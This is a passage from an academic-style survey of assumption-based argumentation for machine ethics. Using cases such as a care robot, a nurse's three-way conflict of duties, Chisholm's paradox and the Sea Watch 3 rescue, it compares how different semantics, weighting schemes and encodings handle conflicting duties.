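*ff4ERA* (2025) makes such a judgment openly. Its fuzzy framework scores several kinds of ethical risk together, including physical harm, violations of autonomy and loss of trust. One of its motivating examples is again a care robot whose patient refuses medication. Experts weight each kind of risk by importance, and the program combines that weight with the risk's level and a certainty factor. In a sensitivity analysis, the experts' weights and the certainty factors influenced the scores most. *ff4ERA* treats this as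 support for the model's design. It also means the scores depend heavily on the experts' priorities, so a patient who disagreed with those priorities would have little reason to accept the result.

Some philosophers doubt that any single scale could represent such choices. Suppose a doctor can't decide whether giving the medicine or withholding it would be better. She may well be just as undecided after learning that the risk is slightly higher. Two numbers on one scale can't represent this, because if the options were exactly equal, the slightest increase in the risk should settle the matter.

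One could reply that the doctor is only unsure which number is greater, and that a small increase would leave her unsure. This is plausible when she lacks medical facts, but less convincing when she knows them all and still can't say how much danger would justify overriding a refusal.

### Reasons with two weights

Yu and colleagues formalise a theory from the philosopher Chris Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) that handles such cases better because it gives each reason two weights. A reason's *justifying weight* counts towards an option being permissible, and its *requiring weight* counts towards the alternative being impermissible. An option is permissible against an alternative if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's total requiring weight. It is permissible overall if this holds for every alternative.

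In Tucker's main example, a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and be severely burned, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Yu and colleagues reproduce his weights:

| Options compared | Justifying weight | Requiring weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| café / watch | 25 / 0 | 25 / 0 | watching is impermissible |
| café / save | 525 / 100 | 25 / 100 | both are permissible |
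| save / watch | 100 / 500 | 100 / 0 | both are permissible |

Avoiding severe burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. You may therefore either go in to save the child or decline to. If you don't go in, you should keep your promise instead of watching. A single weight for the burns could not give this result, because the rescue would be wrong if that weight were greater than the weight of saving the child and compulsory if it were smaller.

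Yu and colleagues treat each option as an argument. One option attacks another if its requiring weight exceeds the other's justifying weight, and the permissible options are those that nothing attacks. In this example, the permissible options are going to the café and saving the child. The set {café, save} lists acts you may choose between, whereas a set in ABA contains assumptions that someone accepts together. Including both options is therefore harmless here, although it made Baldi and colleagues' third extension impossible to follow.

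Suppose the patient's refusal has a justifying weight of 9 and a requiring weight of 5, and the risk has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. Both acts are permissible, because each reason's justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight (9 against 3, and 7 against 5). A slightly higher risk would leave both permissible, which fits the undecided doctor. If the refusal had a requiring weight of 8, giving the medicine would be impermissible. Someone who thinks that medical benefit can never oblige anyone to override a refusal could give the risk no requiring weight. A single number for each reason would hide these moral differences, but each reason now needs two numbers, and justifying and requiring weights still have to share a scale.

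A robot or a judge must also pick one option eventually. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a custody case in which the child has a closer bond with the father (justifying weight 7, requiring weight 3), but the mother lives in a better school district (6 and 2). Awarding custody to either parent is permissible. To choose, they subtract each option's requiring weight from the other's justifying weight. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so he gets custody. With this method, a small difference in weight can again decide the outcome. If the school district had a justifying weight of 8, the margins would be equal, and any further increase would give custody to the mother.

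One parent may also ask for shared custody. Yu and colleagues give the parents' ability to cooperate a justifying weight of 1, which makes shared custody impermissible. A weight of 3 would make it permissible. They describe the weights as illustrative and don't claim that Tucker's ethical theory applies to law.

They prove a result about the structure of the comparisons. Suppose each reason has the same weights whatever the alternative, and either every reason has more justifying than requiring weight or every reason has equal amounts of both. Then there is exactly one complete extension. It is also grounded, preferred and stable, and it contains exactly the permissible options. Neither the burning building nor the custody case with three options meets these conditions. Support for particular weights has to come from judgments about cases, as it did for the care robot's clauses.

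### Degrees of acceptability

Numbers can also show how acceptable a principle is, not just whether it is accepted or rejected. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) give each assumption a *base score* between 0 and 1. Their program calculates the strength of each attacking set by multiplying its members' scores or taking the smallest. It then lowers the scores of the attacked assumptions, recalculates the attacks, and repeats this until the scores settle.

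In a flat framework, one of their methods reduces to a short formula:

```
new score of a = base score of a × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …
```

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the attacks on *a*. In Rapberger and colleagues' example, having a picnic is a bad idea if the weather is bad and no friends are around. The picnic has a base score of 1, bad weather 0.1 and the absence of friends 0.2. Multiplying the last two gives an attack of strength 0.02, so the picnic ends with a score of 0.98. Taking the smaller of the two instead gives an attack of strength 0.1 and a final score of 0.9. If bad weather and the absence of friends both had a base score of 1, the picnic's score would fall to 0.

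The effects of several attacks can accumulate under this formula. Two attacks of strength 0.5 reduce an assumption with a base score of 1 to 0.25. Baldi and colleagues instead take the maximum, so ignoring two attacks of equal weight is no worse than ignoring one.

Only assumptions have base scores, so applying the method to the patient's case means either scoring the principles or turning the facts into assumptions. If respect for autonomy has a base score of 0.9 and beneficence 0.7, their strengths settle at about 0.73 and 0.19. The gap grows because autonomy weakens beneficence, which then attacks autonomy less strongly. But these base scores rank the principles in advance, which Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

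Suppose instead that both principles have a base score of 1, and the risk and the refusal become assumptions with scores of 0.7 and 0.9. Each principle's attack on the other now depends on both assumptions, just as in weighted ABA. If the program multiplies scores, both principles settle at about 0.61 and tie again. If it takes the smallest score, both drop to 0.3, then alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 indefinitely. The refusal's higher score doesn't help autonomy in either case.

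The robot couldn't decide what to do from a score of 0.73 for autonomy either, because the method scores assumptions, not the acts that follow from them. Rapberger and colleagues suggest scoring conclusions as future work. The robot's designers would also have to decide whether a score of 0.19 for beneficence means that beneficence barely matters in this case or that it matters a good deal but is overridden.

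Rapberger and colleagues prove that the scores from their main methods always settle if the attacks contain no cycle. They also prove that the methods have other sensible properties, such as never raising an assumption's score if its attackers are at least as strong as its supporters. With cycles, the scores may not settle, so the researchers tested the methods on 1,440 randomly generated frameworks. The scores settled in about 90% of runs and took around 30 rounds, compared with about 70% and 45 rounds for a method that first converts the framework into separate arguments. The experiments did not compare the scores with anyone's judgment of how acceptable an assumption was.

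## Three duties that defeat one another in a ring

Leo has a cancer that will probably kill him within a year, and he has asked the hospital staff to keep it secret. His frightened mother asks Amir, a nurse, what is wrong. Amir can refuse to discuss Leo, tell her the whole truth, or tell her only that his treatment is going well. The last answer would reveal that Leo is ill but hide how ill he is.

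Amir compares these options in pairs. Refusing seems better than telling her everything, because the news is Leo's to give. Telling her everything seems better than misleading her about something so serious. But misleading her seems better than refusing, because a refusal would leave her terrified and the reassurance would reveal little that she hasn't guessed. So confidentiality (*c*) defeats truthfulness (*t*), truthfulness defeats sparing her distress (*s*), and sparing her distress defeats confidentiality.

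```
secret     ←
asked      ←
frightened ←
refuse     ← secret, c
tell       ← asked, t
reassure   ← frightened, s
t_yields   ← refuse, asked
s_yields   ← tell, frightened
c_yields   ← reassure, secret
```

Three assumptions form eight possible sets. Any set with two or three duties attacks itself. The set {c} attacks *t* but not *s*, so it isn't stable, and because *s* attacks *c*, it isn't admissible either. The sets {t} and {s} fail in the same way. The empty set is admissible, but it isn't stable because it attacks nothing. There is therefore no stable extension, and the empty set is the only complete, preferred, grounded and ideal extension.

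Sceptical acceptance under the stable test now gives absurd results. There are no stable extensions, so every sentence trivially follows from all of them. A program that relied on this would report that Amir should refuse, tell and reassure.

Suppose another patient is due painkillers at six o'clock. Let *p* be the duty to bring them, and suppose no rule derives its contrary. There is still no stable extension, because a stable set would have to settle the ring as well. But {p} is now the grounded extension and the only preferred one. The painkillers have nothing to do with Leo's mother, so wanting a verdict on every duty is less reasonable here than it seemed for a small framework whose duties all bear on one question. *On Independence and SCC-Recursiveness in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) calls sets of assumptions independent, roughly, when information about one set has no effect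 on whether the other is acceptable. Under the stable test, *p* is not independent of the ring in this sense.

### Four duties in a ring

Now suppose that Amir can comfort Leo's mother without revealing anything, by telling her not to worry. Truthfulness still attacks the duty to spare her distress, because the comfort is misleading, but that duty no longer attacks confidentiality. Suppose also that hospital policy requires nurses to refer relatives' questions to the consultant, a cancer specialist. Let *o* be the duty to follow that policy. Amir thinks a frightened woman shouldn't have to wait for the consultant, so *s* attacks *o*. He also thinks the policy outranks Leo's request, even though the referral would give the diagnosis away, so *o* attacks *c*.

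This ring of four has two stable extensions. Under {c, s}, Amir keeps the secret and comforts her. Under {t, o}, he tells her the truth and refers her to the consultant. In each extension, each duty defeats the other's attacker. Accepting every other duty works in any ring with an even number of duties, but fails in an odd ring because it leaves two neighbouring duties both accepted or both rejected.

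Bench-Capon (2016), in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, interprets rings of even length as dilemmas and rings of odd length as paradoxes. In one of his examples, John says that Robin's statement is false, Robin says that Mary's is, and Mary says that John's is. If we believe John, we must reject Robin's statement, which leaves no reason to reject Mary's, and so we must reject John's. With four speakers, we can believe either the first and third or the second and fourth. Bench-Capon thinks we should believe nobody in the ring of three.

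He acknowledges that his intuitions come mainly from legal argument and that other people's differ. He also recommends checking the representation of the arguments before inventing a new semantics. That advice seems especially useful for duties. A listener can suspend judgement about John, but if Amir says nothing, he in effect refuses to answer. The empty extension therefore favours confidentiality in practice, much as it favoured withholding the patient's medicine.

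### Whether the ring is a real conflict

Philosophers disagree about whether morality contains such rings. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012), Tim Willenken argues that it does. On his account, plausible moral principles can give a person stronger reason to do B than A, to do C than B, and to do A than C. If he is right, we must give up either commonsense morality or some plausible views of rationality that rule out such cycles.

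A reply, *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012), argues that the cycles appear only because of an unusual way of distinguishing one action from another. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, attributes them to incomplete descriptions of the cases.

Amir's case gives the critics some support. He saw the reassurance as a small disclosure when he compared it with a refusal, and as a grave deception when he compared it with the truth. With both features in mind, he may decide that refusing is better after all. The encoder would then replace the last rule with s_yields ← refuse, frightened. Confidentiality would attack both other duties and nothing would attack it, so {c} would be the only stable extension and also the grounded extension.

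But Amir could reconsider either of the other comparisons. Reversing the attack on truthfulness makes {t} the only stable extension, and reversing the attack on sparing distress does the same for {s}. The ring shows that the three comparisons don't produce a ranking, but it doesn't show which one to change. Deleting an attack, or ignoring it within a budget, is less satisfactory than reversing it. Without the attack on *c*, the stable extension is {c, s}, which would have Amir both refuse to discuss Leo and say that his treatment is going well.

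The encoder could also keep all three attacks and add their reverses, since the three acts are incompatible. This would produce three stable extensions, each containing one duty. ABA+ would give the same result if Amir tried to enter his comparisons as a ranking. Its rankings are transitive, so if each duty ranks at least as high as the one it defeats, all three rank equally.

The lack of a stable extension therefore comes from encoding Amir's comparisons as one-way attacks. His situation seems better described as a choice between three defensible acts, unless Willenken is right. In that case, the three extensions would obscure the fact that, whatever Amir does, he has stronger reason to do something else.

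### Positions that leave something undecided

When no stable extension exists, the *semi-stable* test can be used instead. A complete set covers its own members and the assumptions it attacks, and leaves the rest undecided. It is semi-stable if no other complete set covers everything it covers and more. If stable extensions exist, they are exactly the semi-stable sets. With only the ring and the painkillers, the semi-stable, preferred and ideal tests all select {p}.

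They differ once another duty conflicts with bringing the painkillers. Suppose a doctor is about to leave the building, and Amir could run after her and ask her to speak to Leo's mother. Let *f* be the duty to fetch her. Amir can't both fetch the doctor and bring the painkillers on time, so *f* and *p* attack each other. Fetching the doctor also removes the need for Amir to reassure Leo's mother himself, so *f* attacks *s*.

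| Test | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Stable | {f, c} |
| Semi-stable | {f, c} |
| Preferred | {p} and {f, c} |
| Ideal and grounded | { } |

Fetching the doctor defeats *s*. This reinstates *c*, which defeats *t*. The set {f, c} therefore settles everything, while {p} leaves the ring undecided. If Amir also faced a second, separate ring, there would be no stable extension, but the other rows would stay the same.

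Under the stable and semi-stable tests, the other patient has to wait for her painkillers because fetching the doctor happens to break an unrelated ring. Nobody judged that her pain mattered less than the conversation with the doctor. The preferred test avoids this by keeping both positions, so it seems the better choice for a framework that covers several people's claims.

### Attackers that are themselves unacceptable

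All these tests require a position to counterattack its attackers, even those that nobody could reasonably accept. *Towards Weak Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Blümel, 2025) illustrates this with a debate about climate change. One participant claims that the climate is changing, and another cites studies. A third has read on social media that everything on the internet is false. Since the studies are online, this distrust combines with them to attack the claim that the climate is changing. The distrust also attacks itself, because it came from the internet too. Nothing else attacks it, so the claim has no defence under these tests.

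*Weak admissibility* lets one ignore such attackers. To test a set, one removes its members and everything they attack. The set is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and none of its remaining attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the remaining arguments. The definition is recursive, but fewer arguments remain at each step, so the process ends. In the debate, the distrust remains but attacks itself, so it can't belong to a conflict-free set, and one can accept both the studies and the claim about the climate.

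Blümel, König and Ulbricht (2024), in *Weak Admissibility for ABA via Abstract Set-Attacks*, show that this works only if one applies the test directly to assumptions. If one first turns the framework into separate arguments, one of them uses the distrust to defeat the distrust. That argument attacks itself, so the test ignores it, leaving the distrust unopposed. The match between assumptions and arguments, which holds for the ordinary tests, therefore fails here.

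Weak admissibility doesn't help Amir choose between the duties in his ring. If he accepts *c*, he removes *c* and *t*, which leaves *s* with nothing to attack it. That makes *s* a serious attacker of *c*, so {c} is not weakly admissible. The same reasoning rules out {t} and {s}.

Weak admissibility does change the result for a duty outside the ring. Suppose Amir has promised his daughter to be home by seven, and telling Leo's mother the truth would mean staying with her for the evening. Truthfulness then attacks the promise, which attacks nothing. The ordinary tests don't accept the promise, because only *c* could defend it. Weak admissibility accepts it, because no weakly admissible set contains *t*. Blümel, König and Ulbricht want this result for what they call an innocent bystander.

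Bench-Capon would leave such a bystander undecided. If Mary says that John's statements are false and both belong to a ring of three, he sees no reason to believe John about his birthplace merely because we can't accept what Mary says. His view seems right for Amir's promise too. Amir might still tell the truth, and if he does, he shouldn't leave straight afterwards. The climate debate is different because nobody could coherently accept, on the internet's authority, that everything on the internet is false. Weak admissibility treats the two cases alike. It also takes a lot of computation, and Blümel suggests approximating it in practice.

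### Principles that entail other principles

None of the duties so far entails another. Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger (2025), in *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation*, point out that assumptions in ethical deliberation often depend on each other, which a flat framework can't represent. An abstract example from Čyras and colleagues shows what changes. Let *b* be respect for persons, *a* the duty to honour a patient's refusal, and *c* now the duty to treat her:

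```
a        ← b
c_yields ← b
a_yields ← c
```

Respect for persons entails honouring the refusal and attacks the duty to treat, which attacks honouring the refusal. Nothing attacks respect for persons.

In a non-flat framework, an extension must be *closed*, meaning that it contains every assumption derivable from it. The set {b} isn't closed, because *a* follows from it. Anyone who accepts respect for persons must also accept honouring the refusal and be able to defend it. An admissible set has to counterattack only the closed sets that attack it.

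The set {a, b} is closed and conflict-free, and it attacks *c*, so it is stable. The set {c} is admissible because it defends itself against the closed set {a, b} by attacking *a*. It can't counterattack *b*, but it doesn't have to, because {b} isn't closed. Adding either other assumption to {c} would create a conflict, so {c} is preferred. It isn't stable, because nothing attacks *b*.

Čyras and colleagues also describe {c} and the empty set as complete, but by their own definition neither is. Since nothing attacks *b*, every set defends it, and a complete set must contain whatever it defends. The only complete extension is {a, b}, so it is also the grounded extension. The ideal extension is empty because {a, b} and {c} have no members in common, whereas in a flat framework the ideal extension always contains the grounded one.

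Deleting the rule a ← b makes the framework flat. The set {b} then counts as an attacker that {c} can't counterattack, so the only preferred extension is {a, b}. The duty to treat is therefore defensible only because respect for persons entails something that the duty to treat can attack. A doctor who accepts only the duty to treat leaves respect for persons undecided. If respect for persons really entails honouring the refusal, she ought to reject both. Adding the rule b_yields ← c would force her to do so and make {c} stable.

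### When there is no extension at all

The empty set is always admissible in a flat framework, but a non-flat framework may have no admissible set. Suppose an officer's only order to a soldier is to disregard all orders. Let *a* now be the assumption that this order binds the soldier. The encoder treats *a* as a fact because the officer gave the order, and adds a rule deriving the contrary of *a* from *a*. The empty set isn't closed, because *a* follows from it. Every closed set contains *a* and so attacks itself. This example has the same form as one from Čyras and colleagues, who also prove that a preferred and an ideal extension exist whenever the empty set is closed.

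Other frameworks have preferred extensions but no complete or grounded one. Suppose nothing attacks Amir's duty to keep Leo's secret or his duty to answer Leo's mother, but together they entail a self-defeating duty to inform her without revealing anything. Each of the original duties is a preferred extension on its own. Since nothing attacks either duty, a complete extension would have to contain both, and therefore the self-defeating duty as well. This simplifies an example from Berthold and colleagues.

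Weak admissibility doesn't solve the soldier's problem, because ignoring attacks from a self-defeating assumption doesn't help when closure forces every set to include it. Berthold and colleagues have more success with *strong admissibility*, under which no assumption may contribute to its own defence. They relax closure so that a set may leave out entailed assumptions it doesn't defend, which restores the properties they want. The same change doesn't repair weak admissibility.

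### Finding extensions in large frameworks

Checking every set by hand is easy with three duties, but thirty duties have more than a billion sets. Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues (2025) note in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* that deciding whether an assumption belongs to at least one stable extension is *NP-complete*. A program can quickly check whether a given set is stable, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find one quickly in every framework. The decision problem is no harder for non-flat frameworks, though Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues (2024) report in *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* that most tools handle only flat ones.

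Answer-set solvers, which find solutions to logic programs, usually avoid trying every set. A translation replaces each assumption with the condition that its contrary can't be derived, so one of Amir's original rules becomes refuse ← secret, not c_yields. The solver then guesses whether an assumption holds and works out the consequences. If *c* holds, *t* fails, so *s* holds, which defeats *c*. If *c* fails, *t* holds, so *s* fails, and *c* must hold because nothing defeats it. Both guesses end in a contradiction, so after two attempts instead of eight, the solver reports that there is no solution.

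For very large frameworks, Gehlot and colleagues trained neural networks to predict which assumptions belong to at least one stable extension. They represented each framework as a graph of sentences and rules. They used 380 frameworks from a 2023 solver competition and 19,500 generated ones, and held back a quarter for testing. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted acceptances that are correct with the share of true acceptances that the network finds, and has a maximum of 1. The networks scored 0.65 overall and just over 0.7 on small competition frameworks, where an earlier network for abstract arguments scored 0.5.

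Gehlot and colleagues also used the predictions to build whole extensions. Their program accepts the assumption with the highest score, simplifies the framework, and repeats until it finishes or meets a contradiction. F1 was above 0.85 for frameworks with 10 sentences but about 0.58 for large ones. On 15 of the hardest frameworks, with 4,000 to 5,000 sentences each, the program took an average of 192 seconds and had an F1 of 0.68. An exact solver, ASPforABA, took 435 seconds.

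Saving four minutes seems a poor reason to accept a partly wrong set of moral principles. The exact solver finished 380 of the competition's 400 frameworks within ten minutes each, and the ethical examples in the literature are far smaller than the hardest of those. The approximate program also handles odd rings badly. For Amir's three duties, it would accept whichever one the network scored highest, detect the contradiction only later, and return what it had accepted so far, giving him a definite answer even though no stable extension exists.

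Dividing a framework into parts can save time without losing accuracy. In *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran (2026) split a flat framework into a bottom part and a top part, so that nothing in the top attacks the bottom. A program finds an extension of the bottom, simplifies the top to reflect it, and solves what remains. They prove that combining the results gives exactly the extensions of the whole framework under the stable, admissible, complete, preferred and grounded tests. Forty assumptions have about a trillion subsets, whereas two groups of twenty have about two million in total, although a program may have to solve the top again for each extension of the bottom.

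The simplification adds at most one rule and one assumption. Buraglio and colleagues haven't yet tested the method's speed. They cite a 2011 study of abstract frameworks in which splitting made programs 60% faster on average, and they plan a similar experiment for ABA.

Splitting would separate the painkillers from Amir's ring, but it can't divide the ring, because each duty in it depends on another. Buraglio and colleagues offer a looser version for such cases, which works for stable extensions and lets the top attack *k* of the assumptions used in the bottom. The program guesses whether each of these assumptions holds, then checks the guesses against the top. This requires at most 2*k* extra rules and assumptions. Amir's ring needs only one such guess, and neither option leads to a stable extension.

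## A student with a grant and the line between duties and facts

Alice has a grant and a place on a course that charges fees. These facts are compatible, but a natural-looking ABA encoding makes them conflict. *Constrained Derivation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Buraglio, Dvořák and colleagues, 2023) uses her case to show what can go wrong when a framework treats all rules alike.

Under the university's rules, accepted applicants count as eligible students, eligible students must pay the tuition fee, and students who pay the fee count as self-funding. A student with a grant is not self-funding. Buraglio and colleagues take *accepted* and *grant* as assumptions, with *self_funding* as the contrary of *grant*:

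```
eligible     ← accepted
must_pay     ← eligible
self_funding ← must_pay
```

Given *accepted*, the first rule implies that Alice is eligible, the second that she must pay, and the third that she is self-funding. So {accepted} attacks {grant}. Buraglio and colleagues describe this as a conflict, but the attack goes only one way. Nothing attacks *accepted*, so {accepted} is the only stable extension and the grounded one. Every test therefore rejects Alice's grant because she has a duty to pay.

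The mistake is in the third rule, which in English applies to students who pay but in the encoding applies to students who must pay. Adding an exception that releases grant holders from the fee would only hide the mistake, because a classmate with no grant who has never paid would still count as self-funding.

### Rules about duties and rules about what counts

The example comes from Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, which uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Searle. *Regulative* rules state what people must or may do. *Constitutive* rules state what counts as what, and institutions such as money and marriage depend on them. For example, a signature on a paper that states the terms counts as a contract, but a signature practised on a blank sheet does not. A duty to pay may then follow from the contract under a regulative rule.

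Pigozzi and van der Torre propose a test called *realism*, which requires that adding regulative rules never change the facts, including institutional facts such as who is a student. The encoding of Alice's case fails this test because the framework accepts both of her assumptions without the rule that eligible students must pay, but adding that rule makes her lose her grant. They compare this kind of error to wishful thinking, like that of someone who concludes that she will review a paper because she ought to.

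Buraglio and colleagues prevent the error by restricting the order in which an argument can use rules. The encoder sorts the rules into kinds and draws a *derivation graph*, whose arrows show which kind may follow which. In Alice's case, a regulative rule may follow a constitutive one, but not the reverse. The third rule therefore cannot follow the second, and the framework accepts both the place and the grant.

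Derivation graphs extend ABA, but they are often unnecessary. Buraglio and colleagues prove that deleting certain rules has the same effect as using a graph if the graph has one node for each kind of rule and no sentence is the head of rules of two kinds. In Alice's case, the encoder would delete the third rule, but then a student who really does pay would no longer count as self-funding.

A graph can do more than deletion when one sentence stands for both an act and a duty:

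```
pay          ← transfer
pay          ← eligible
self_funding ← pay
```

The first rule is constitutive, since a bank transfer counts as paying, and the second is regulative. If a graph lets constitutive rules follow each other, but not follow regulative ones, a student is self-funding when she has transferred the money but not when she only owes it. Deleting the last rule would block both conclusions. But whoever writes the rules can get the right result in plain ABA by using *paid* in the first and last rules and *must_pay* in the second. This seems the better repair, because anyone reading the rules can see which sentences are about duties. It also avoids blocking legitimate arguments, which Buraglio and colleagues acknowledge graphs can do. One of their graphs stops any regulative rule from applying directly to an assumption.

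ABA attaches no meaning to its sentences, so it can't detect when an encoder has used the same sentence in two senses. In the case of the patient who refused her medicine, *give* meant that the robot ought to give it. If a nurse had already forced the medicine on her and the encoder recorded this as the fact *give*, the framework would reject the principle of respect for autonomy because the nurse had violated that principle.

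### Jones doesn't go

Violations are harder to handle when they create new duties. In a scenario from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* identifies two inferences that give opposite answers about whether Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming to help. In the first, he ought to go, and he ought to tell them if he goes, so he ought to tell them. In the second, he isn't going, and he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, so he ought not to tell them. The second answer is the sensible one, since telling them would leave them waiting for help that never comes.

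A naive encoding uses the same sentences for acts and duties:

```
stay     ←
go       ← duty_to_go
tell     ← go, duty_to_tell
not_tell ← stay, duty_not_to_tell
```

If the contrary of each duty is the opposite act, then *stay* is the contrary of *duty_to_go*. Because *stay* is a fact, even the empty set attacks *duty_to_go*. As a result, no argument for *tell* is acceptable, and *duty_not_to_tell* defeats *duty_to_tell*. The only stable extension is {duty_not_to_tell}, which is also the grounded extension.

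This gives the right advice about telling the neighbours, but it implies that Jones has no duty to go because he didn't go. The framework treats his violation of the duty as an exception to it, like the second helper who released the traveller from stopping at the accident. *Session 3*, a set of seminar notes from Ruhr University Bochum, distinguishes violations from exceptions using the example of killing. Killing someone doesn't cancel the duty not to kill, and we should still hold the killer accountable for violating it.

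The encoder could instead give *duty_to_go* a contrary that no rule derives. There would then be two stable extensions, one in which Jones tells the neighbours and one in which he doesn't. In each, he both goes and stays at home.

Separate sentences for acts and duties solve both problems:

```
stays          ←
ought_go       ← duty_to_go
ought_tell     ← ought_go, still_open, duty_to_tell
ought_not_tell ← stays, duty_not_to_tell
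violation      ← ought_go, stays
```

The assumption *still_open* means that Jones can still go, and its contrary is *stays*. No rule derives the contrary of any duty.

| Encoding | Stable extensions | What follows about Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and duties share sentences, and staying defeats the duty to go | {duty_not_to_tell} | He doesn't tell them, and has no duty to go |
| Acts and duties share sentences, and nothing defeats the duty to go | {duty_to_go, duty_to_tell} and {duty_to_go, duty_not_to_tell} | He goes and stays, and the extensions disagree about telling |
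| Separate sentences | {duty_to_go, duty_to_tell, duty_not_to_tell} | He ought to go, has violated that duty, and ought not to tell them |

The last encoding is still plain ABA. Another rule could derive a duty to apologise from *violation*, similar to the rescuer's duty to give Ben's family an explanation.

The assumption *still_open* is there because Jones has to tell his neighbours today that he is coming tomorrow. His duty to tell them can't wait until he has gone, so it has to be derived from his duty to go. Deriving one duty from another is called *deontic detachment*, and Pigozzi and van der Torre explain why it is controversial with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't seem to follow that you ought to eat heartily, because you may not exercise. An encoder should make the duty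 to eat depend on the exercise itself, but make Jones's duty to tell his neighbours depend on his duty to go, for as long as he can still fulfil it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists temporal solutions as one family among several, and *still_open* is a crude version of one.

### Arguing that a norm doesn't apply

Van Berkel and Straßer (2022), in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, distinguish duties from facts in a separate argumentation system by labelling each formula as a fact, an obligation or a constraint. A norm pairs a condition with what is obligatory under it, and the resulting obligations must be consistent with the constraints.

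In Jones's case, the constraint is that he doesn't go. The system's logic then produces an argument that the norm requiring him to go is inapplicable. This defeats the argument that he ought to go, and the argument that he ought to tell his neighbours, which depends on the same norm. The single stable extension supports only the obligation not to tell them.

Because the logic generates the attacks from inconsistencies, an encoder can't leave one out by mistake. The argument against the norm also explains why Jones has no obligation to tell his neighbours. However, the obligation to go is missing from the conclusions, as it was in the naive encoding. That is reasonable if the question is what Jones should do now that he isn't going. A program that also has to work out what he owes his neighbours needs to record the violated duty.

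Pigozzi and van der Torre distinguish violations from two other kinds of conflict, which helps in deciding what should count as an attack. In their examples, one student copies someone's work without credit. This counts as plagiarism, so the student must resit the exam. The duty not to copy still stands, and the copying shouldn't attack it. Another student has a valid student card but is suspended, so one rule counts him as a student and another doesn't. An applicant must send the university a certified copy of his passport, which his country's law forbids. The last two cases are conflicts between rules, and an encoder would normally represent them as attacks.

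### Murdering gently

Separating duties from facts doesn't remove every false conflict. In a puzzle published by James Forrester in 1984, the law forbids murder, but anyone who commits murder ought to do it gently. If someone ought to murder gently, it seems they ought to murder.

Buraglio and colleagues' encoding assumes that a person commits murder and that murder is forbidden. One rule derives the duty to murder gently from the murder, and another uses that duty to derive the contrary of the prohibition. Although duties already have their own sentences, the assumption that the person commits murder still attacks the prohibition. The prohibition is also a fact, so the framework isn't flat. If extensions have to be closed, no set is admissible, as in the case of the soldier whose only order was to disregard orders.

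Buraglio and colleagues block the attack with a graph that limits each argument to one rule. Here this has the same effect as deleting the second rule, but in a larger framework it would also prevent every other argument with more than one step. Deleting the rule is more precise. It is also well justified, because the rule relies on the principle that a duty to do something extends to whatever the act involves, which defenders of moral dilemmas already reject.

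They also suggest that representing conflicts between duties may require non-flat ABA, because rules derive the duties and only assumptions have contraries. This is necessary only if we treat the duties themselves as assumptions. If we instead assume that the law binds, and use a rule to derive the prohibition from that assumption, the framework is flat. A flat framework of this kind was enough to represent the rescuer's conflicting duties to Ann and Ben.

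### When nothing forbids an act

People usually regard an act as permitted if nothing forbids it. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, calls this *weak permission*, meaning that one can't derive an obligation not to do the act. A *strong permission* requires a norm that explicitly allows the act.

The encoder represents weak permission in ABA by adding an assumption that the act is permitted, with the obligation not to do it as the contrary. This causes difficulty when obligations conflict, as Governatori shows with the rescue ship Sea Watch 3. In 2019, maritime law required the ship to assist vessels in distress, while an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. According to Governatori, maritime law also requires a ship to alert the authorities and keep clear if it is permitted not to assist.

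Let *maritime* be the assumption that maritime law binds, and *decree* the assumption that the decree binds. Their contraries are *maritime_yields* and *decree_yields*, respectively. The assumptions *may_refrain* and *may_assist* have the contraries *ought_assist* and *ought_refrain*, respectively.

```
distress         ←
in_zone          ←
ought_assist     ← distress, maritime
ought_refrain    ← in_zone, decree
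decree_yields    ← ought_assist
maritime_yields  ← ought_refrain
ought_keep_clear ← may_refrain
```

The stable extensions are {maritime, may_assist} and {decree, may_refrain}, and the grounded extension is empty. Neither obligation holds sceptically, nor does either permission, so a cautious captain can't conclude that she must assist or that she may refrain. Governatori proves that this happens whenever two applicable obligations directly conflict, whether acceptance is tested with the grounded extension or sceptically with the stable extensions.

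The gap has practical consequences. Suppose the ship alerts the authorities but stays and helps. If the conflict leaves it with a weak permission to refrain, it had a duty to keep clear and has broken it. If there is no such permission, it has done nothing wrong by staying. (An Italian tribunal held that maritime law prevailed in the actual case. An encoder who agreed would delete the rule for *maritime_yields*, and the duty to keep clear would no longer follow from any extension.)

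Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a new test for such cases. It accepts a weak permission once it has rejected every argument for the opposite obligation, and it rejects both obligations when the conflict between them is unresolved. The ship is then permitted to assist and permitted to refrain. This goes beyond standard ABA because it changes the tests. An encoder could get the same result in ABA by adding rules that derive both *maritime_yields* and *decree_yields* whenever the laws conflict, much as Prakken's principle discredited both spies, but would have to anticipate each conflict.

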